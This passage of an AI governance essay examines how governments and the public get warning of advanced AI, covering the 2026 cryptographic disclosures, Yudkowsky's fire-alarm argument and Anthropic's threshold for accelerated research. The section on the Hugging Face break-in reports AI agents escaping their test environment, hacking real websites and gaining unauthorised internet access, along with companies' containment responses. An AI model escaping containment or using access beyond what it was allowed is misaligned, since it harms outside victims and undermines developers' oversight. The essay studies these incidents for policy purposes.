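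These cases show that a government can respond within days when it already has a suitable power and knows about the model. But the government has not published the framework, so outsiders can't tell which models it covers or, as Conner notes, whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to avoid ordinary rulemaking, in which agencies publish proposed rules for public comment. Rulemaking would have given more people notice, but it would have taken longer.

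The US government may not be the only one to learn about an advanced AI early. Lifland and colleagues think that if a US company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself. Chinese intelligence could then know more about the system than most members of Congress do.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

The disclosure of cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026 is an unusually clear example of unequal notice. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

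| Who | What they learned | When |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at the companies | The weaknesses and how to find them | Exact dates withheld |
| US government | The companies' findings | In private talks that began in the summer |
| British government | That the discovery was new and valid | By 3 December, exact date not public |
| Public | That some cryptography in use was affected | 2 December |
| Public | That Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses | 5 December |

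VandeHei reported the summer talks, in which the companies described faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. If the companies had already found the weaknesses by then, the US government had roughly two to five months' more notice than the public. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard from its American partner through classified channels. Countries without such a partner may have learned from the news.

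It is harder to say how much notice rival developers had. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, so neither needed the other's warning, and VandeHei reports that Google had made similar progress to a lesser extent. A developer that had not thought to look for such weaknesses learned on 2 December that they existed.

The recommended response is to switch to *post-quantum cryptography*, which is designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. The companies say the new US standards use different mathematics and don't share these weaknesses. But replacing cryptography takes far longer than the public's few days of confusion or the government's few months of private knowledge.

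- Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.
- Google has an internal target of 2029, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.
- Britain wants its highest-priority systems switched by the end of 2030 and did not change that date after the discovery.
- Reports of the US federal deadline differ. Otto gives 2030 for the whole transition. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, say that agencies have until 2035, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems.

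An extra four months of notice matters a great deal to a company that could switch in six months, but little to an agency that needs four years. It also matters to people who bought equipment in the meantime. The NSA (2026) warned that some devices have cryptography built in so deeply that owners may have to replace the hardware. Anyone who bought such a device in October did so without information that the government already had, and could be using it for a decade.

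### The case for secrecy and its cost

Publishing the methods would have helped attackers immediately, while most defenders would have needed years to switch. Software companies often keep a flaw secret until they can release a fix, but these weaknesses are in the mathematics, so there is no quick fix. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials also feared that China would steal the work. If the companies had announced in the summer that they had found something, before they had any advice to offer, they might have caused panic without making anyone safer.

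Secrecy is less useful when others can make the same discovery. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that a third could too. If the nearest hostile laboratory is six months behind, secrecy gives defenders at most six months, and only those who know about the problem can use that time.

The delay also exposes messages that later action can't protect. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they are able to. Each month before an organisation switches adds to the messages exposed in this way, even if nobody can break the encryption yet. Because the NSA both protects American communications and reads foreign ones, it could have its own reasons to keep a weakness quiet. No public evidence shows that it did so here, and VandeHei reports that the agency issued its warning sooner than the companies expected.

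When the public warning came, it was too vague to interpret. The agency and two other US government bodies said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", yet the NSA told operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up immediately, without naming a broken algorithm. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes the increasingly dire speculation that followed, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

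The timing made the confusion worse. Two days before the warning, Anthropic had published separate research on possible long-term weaknesses in two of the new post-quantum standards. Otto's article presented the warning as following from that research, and British officials had to explain the next day that the two were unrelated. Someone who thought the new standards were the problem might put off switching to them, which is the opposite of what the NSA wanted.

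Anthropic had handled its published research differently. Matishak and Martin report that it showed the results to outside cryptographers and the government before releasing them for others to examine. Releasing them was easier because they posed no practical threat to current systems. For the more serious weaknesses, the companies could keep their methods secret and still tell people earlier that a problem existed, which systems to check and how urgently to act. Whether to name the affected algorithms would be harder to decide, because naming them would help defenders set priorities but also show attackers where to look.

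Accounts differ on whether the government also tried to slow the research. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause it, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency disputes claims that it requested a pause. The companies argue that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such work, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. A pause could delay an attack if the companies are well ahead of everyone else, but otherwise it would mainly reduce the defenders' notice.

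Companies have less reason to keep secret how fast AI is improving, because a figure for the speed of their research helps competitors much less than the methods behind it. Anthropic cited such methods as its reason for removing evidence from METR's report. If companies published these figures every month, the three months between August and November in the calculation above would shrink to one at most, but the law would still be about five months late.

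## Choosing warning signs and getting them acted on

Months of notice help only if people act on the warning. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky predicted that no event before the arrival of AGI would get people to act together. A fire alarm lets people leave a building without worrying that they will look foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. It does this even though most alarms are false and smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire. He thought signs of advanced AI would be more like the smoke, because somebody can always explain them away and whoever reacts first risks embarrassment.

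### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's main evidence was an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in questionnaires in a room while smoke poured in through a vent, and the experimenters waited six minutes to see whether anyone would report it.

| People in the room | Tests | Share in which somebody reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student | 24 | 75% |
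| Three students | 8 | 38% |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 | 10% |

Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. If students in groups of three had each been as likely to report it, at least one would have done so in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). But five of the eight groups reported nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

Yudkowsky thinks the students were trying to look calm while they watched one another, and that people in this position mistake their fear of embarrassment for doubt about the danger. But the students who stayed said afterwards that they had thought the smoke was something harmless, such as steam or vapour from the air conditioning. They may have reasoned that the others would have moved if it were dangerous. The difference matters for AI because stronger evidence helps people who are wrong about the danger, while people who fear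 embarrassment need someone else to act first.

The experiment also differs greatly from AI policy. Only ten students sat with the actors, and all the students had just six minutes to respond, while AI researchers have been arguing about the danger for years.

In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), her reply to the essay, Grace agreed that fear of looking foolish can stop a group from acting, but thought fire alarms were the wrong model for how groups overcome it. People often ignore real alarms, and they often respond to weaker signals, such as mounting evidence or other people's concern. If she is right, the lack of one unmistakable sign matters less, because many smaller signs can together lead people to act. Practice probably helps too, since school drills teach children to leave when the bell rings, whatever they think of the evidence.

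### Signs that came and went

Yudkowsky gave two reasons why even experts would recognise the signs late. First, progress depends on the people who know most, so a researcher with average knowledge can think a problem is decades from being solved when another team has nearly solved it. He added that Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi misjudged even their own work. Second, experts judge difficulty by the tools they have today. He asked how far back one would have to go for a single graduate student, using current tools, to match in a week everything the whole field could do with neural networks at that earlier date. The most common answer was five years.

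He once tested a panel of well-known researchers, most of whom had been agreeing that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a score of 80 or 90% on *Winograd schemas*, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.

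The table lists achievements that people had treated as signs of AGI, or that Yudkowsky expected sceptics to call missing until almost the end.

| Achievement | When AI managed it |
|---|---|
| Beating the world chess champion | 1997 |
| Beating a top professional at Go | 2016 |
| About 90% on Winograd schemas | 2019 |
| Holding a sensible conversation | 2022, with ChatGPT |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad | 2025 |
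| New results in computer science | 2026 |

None of them led to a general response. Yudkowsky thought this was partly reasonable. People are unsure how hard each task is, so the first impressive tasks that AI manages tend to be those whose difficulty they had most overestimated. When a computer beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, observers learned much more about how easy chess was than about progress in AI. But anyone can say the same about every later achievement. A forecaster can guard against this by writing down beforehand what an achievement would show and how much time it would leave.

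He did imagine a sudden flood of papers solving deep problems at an increasing pace, and guessed that it might lead cautious people to say AGI was perhaps 15 years away. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 closely resembled that flood. He was right that experts would still disagree, since Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. But he underestimated how short a timeline respected people would publicly take seriously. Christiano has given superintelligence a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year.

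Companies have spoken up as well. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, according to Brinsa. By then such warnings were respectable without an alarm, so if embarrassment had been the main obstacle to slowing development, it should have begun to slow.

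### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz describes most of the harm as a by-product of what the agents were trying to do, and says the harm included damage to OpenAI's own training process. Unlike earlier warning signs, the event happened outside the laboratory, it had a victim, and nobody could dismiss it as a trick for passing a test.

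It quickly alerted Anthropic's security staff, who went back through the company's records and found a test in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times. In three of those cases, a model had hacked a real website. The company hadn't noticed this earlier, and spot checks would probably not have helped, because a random sample of 1,000 cases would have had about a 2% chance of including any of the three.

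Anthropic estimates the risk that its models will cause severe harm by acting against their developers' intentions. On 14 August it raised that estimate from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. But Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also reported that the company was not slowing development broadly.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of part of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported at the time. It made a longer list of changes after a second failure, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now trains such models without a live internet connection and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.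 The second model got online about two months after the break-in, which suggests that the first warning was not enough to get the problem fixed, even at the company that caused it.

Outside investigators took longer. METR published an independent study of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. By mid-October the European Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web. In early December Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report, said that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month, about five months after the break-in. Some lawyers argue that European law exempts this kind of testing because it is research.

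People who could fix part of the problem themselves responded to the incident within weeks, and a regulator that already had powers responded within months. Congress had passed no law in response by early December. The companies paused for between eleven days and two weeks to deal with containment, not to slow the approach to advanced AI.

The current version of Anthropic's safety rules, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains why the company won't make that decision alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An alarm that everybody hears removes the embarrassment described in Yudkowsky's essay, but it doesn't remove this competition. A student who leaves a smoky room loses nothing if the others stay, whereas a company that stops may lose its lead, its customers and its influence over what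 happens next.

The break-in was also a poor guide to when AI would match top experts, though it showed that agents could do damage and that their containment was weak. Cotra considers METR's November report on the pace of research at Anthropic a much more important update. That report reached the public within hours, through stories such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But it presented a ratio with a wide margin of error and involved no victim, so the most useful signs for judging timing may not be the ones that prompt people to act.

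### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

One way to get people to act on a dull but informative sign is to set a threshold beforehand. People then argue about what should count, and what should follow, before anyone knows who will lose out, and nobody has to be the first to call for action if the sign appears.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the most relevant example. The company will consider it met in either of two situations:

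- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that are probably connected with the automation of AI research.

The second means that the pace doubles relative to both the rate the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. The trend must also look likely to accelerate progress further.

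Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each used to triple every year, so effective compute rose ninefold. At double the rate, it would rise 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. If training compute still tripled, the efficiency of algorithms would have to rise 27-fold.

Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again on 8 July. The July revision settled how to treat steady progress that would have been much slower without AI. Suppose ideas have become so hard to find that a company working without AI would progress at half its old rate, and AI restores the old rate. AI has doubled the pace, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, since the same balance could continue for years. The change is defensible because Anthropic wants to detect the start of a runaway process, but it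 also means that AI could take over most of a laboratory's research without crossing the threshold.

A week later came the date that the company's next safety assessment covers.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Anthropic revises its threshold |
| 15 July | Cut-off date for the models in its August assessment |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the assessment and judges that it has not met the threshold |
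| Early November | Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its view that the July models had plausibly crossed it |

Anthropic admitted in the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026) that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before, because its best internal tests could no longer keep up with the models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The private version expressed more doubt. Brinsa reports that its central estimate of the speed-up was just under a factor of two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagreed about whether the early warning had already been triggered.

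The available measurements made the disagreement hard to avoid. METR's main estimate of 1.9 was so close to two that errors in the models' scores alone would leave roughly a 40% chance that the true figure was above two. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, although a threshold of exactly two requires that judgment.

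Different measures also showed different amounts of progress, and an official who watched only Anthropic's capability index would have seen very little. Anthropic's best model in July was one it calls Model 2 and does not plan to release. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on the index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

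External review has helped. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous assessment, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research and had neglected the danger of research accelerating without being fully automated. METR expected Anthropic to amend the public version as a result. In both cases, though, the review came out about three months after the assessment, and the company's chief executive and McCandlish make the official judgment.

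### What crossing the threshold would do

The usefulness of a threshold depends on the action attached to it, and Anthropic has weakened that action. In its first policy, in 2023, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. The version that took effect in February 2026 separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

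If Anthropic decides that a model has crossed the threshold, it must now have outsiders review any assessment of that model it publishes with significant redactions. The reviewers see a nearly complete copy, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. It also plans ambitious security projects, detailed logs of all critical AI development, and better tests of its models' behaviour. It promises to delay development only in certain cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model but cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. That condition is hard to meet while OpenAI and Google are close behind.

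Mowshowitz takes such policies "seriously" but no longer literally. If a model technically crosses a line but seems harmless, he expects the company to move the line, and if a model stays below the line but is obviously dangerous, he expects the company to act anyway. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. But he objects to relying on good judgment instead of a rule, because a rule binds people when they are in a hurry and have reasons to make an exception. He would let companies relax a rule that proves too strict, but would demand much better reasons for doing so when a model is about to break it.

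The policy's wording could reduce this problem. A company could commit to treating the threshold as crossed unless it can show otherwise, so that doubt would be a reason to act. An outside body could make the judgment. The policy could also set a date by which the agreed action must start, since at present the time allowed for acting begins only when Anthropic decides that it has crossed the threshold.

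### False alarms and misses

A higher alarm threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real cases. The table compares three thresholds, each a level of measured progress relative to the old pace. It assumes 1,000 assessments like the one in August, and that AI has really caused a dramatic acceleration in 100 of them.

| Level that triggers the alarm | Real cases caught | Real cases missed | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
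|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 95 | 5 | 180 | 35% |
| 2 times | 65 | 35 | 18 | 78% |
| 2.5 times | 30 | 70 | 2 | 94% |

The figures are invented, but they are about what would result if the true pace were either 1.2 or 2.2 times the old one and measurements were typically wrong by a quarter. The last column comes from *Bayes' rule*, which combines how likely something was beforehand with how well the evidence fits. For the lowest trigger, which catches 95% of real cases and sounds in 20% of the others, the chance that an alarm is right is

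(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 35%

The starting assumption that 10% of cases are real matters as much as the quality of the measurement. If only 1% were real, the same alarm would be right 5% of the time, and if half were real, it would be right 83% of the time. Two people who agree on how accurate a reading is can therefore disagree about whether to act on it if they start from different estimates of that share. The share can also change over time, so an alarm that deserved little attention in 2023 might deserve a great deal in 2026.

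An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on. Going from the middle trigger to the lowest one catches 30 more real cases and adds 162 false alarms. It is the better choice if missing a real case does more than 5.4 times as much harm as a false alarm (162 ÷ 30). If the response is to invite an outside auditor, a false alarm takes some staff time and the lowest trigger is clearly better. If the response is to shut down a company's research for a year, the answer is less obvious. Repeated false alarms also make people stop listening, which the table doesn't account for.

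Two steps can catch more real cases than one without raising more false alarms. If the lowest trigger starts an independent check that confirms 90% of real cases and wrongly confirms 10% of the others, the two steps together would catch about 86 of the 100 real cases, with 18 false alarms. The single trigger at twice the old pace also gives 18 false alarms but catches only 65 real cases. Anthropic's policy mentions possible earlier or easier thresholds that would require milder measures, but doesn't set any for this risk.

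This advantage depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. METR relied on Anthropic's data, so an error in the data could have misled both. The second check also takes time, and METR's lasted eleven weeks before publication. If the pace of AI progress really has doubled, a company makes as much progress in those eleven weeks as it used to make in about five months.

### Preparing without a reliable sign

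If no sign is clear enough, planners have to decide without one. Yudkowsky argued for starting early, using an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers detected a spacecraft that would land in thirty years, people would not wait until it was closer to think about it. Yudkowsky argued that anyone with a good reason to wait could produce a schedule of what to do and when. He suspected that most people who said "later" had no such schedule and would say the same the following year.

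A period without warning signs is also weaker evidence than it seems that advanced AI is far off. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should expect to need 20 more rolls each time, even just before rolling the 1. If advanced AI depends on a discovery that could come at any moment, forecasters could be well calibrated and still see nothing unusual the month before it arrives.

The case for waiting is that early work may be aimed at the wrong thing. Much of the early writing on AI safety assumed a program that would rewrite its own code, but companies built something else. More recently, Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a reason for stricter safeguards. A year later the company decided that this ability, at the level it had specified, did not require them. It also stopped listing detailed safeguards for future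 models because it found such lists too rigid. People who wait can use better tools and study the systems that actually exist.

The relative strength of these arguments depends on the forecast. Suppose a safety measure takes 18 months to put in place. Suppose also that it has a 60% chance of suiting the first advanced AI if work starts in January 2027, and a 95% chance if work starts a year later, when the AI's form is clearer. Multiplying each figure by the chance that the measure is ready in time gives the chance that it is both ready and suitable. The chance of being ready in time is calculated by assuming a constant monthly risk, as for the draft law.

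| Forecast | Start in January 2027 | Start in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% chance of advanced AI before 2028 | 12% | 7% |
| 35% chance before 2028 | 31% | 32% |
| Erdil's 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 | 51% | 72% |

With the middle forecast, starting now and waiting are almost equally good. Starting now is better for people who expect AI sooner, even though much of their work may be wasted, while waiting is better for people who agree with Erdil. The case for starting early is stronger if early work is easy to adapt, because a team that starts in 2027 and corrects its course a year later may keep most of its head start. Yudkowsky recommended a small version of this to people who planned to work on the problem later. He suggested that every six months they spend a couple of hours devising the best plan they could for making AGI safe, do some useful work on it, and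 publish it even if it embarrassed them.

Some measures are worth taking under all three forecasts because they are useful whatever form advanced AI takes and whenever it arrives. Companies can record what their internal models do and search the records regularly, rather than only after an accident at another company. They can protect employees who report problems, and Anthropic's policy already promises not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns. Governments can decide in advance who may order a halt and practise giving the order. Better security against theft helps whether the target is a model, an algorithm or a method for breaking codes.

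Governments can also ask for evidence that already exists. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees that members of Congress should want to see METR's full report. A subpoena would let them read the evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version and judge whether it already amounts to a warning. Congress could issue one without passing a new law or taking a view on what will happen in 2027.
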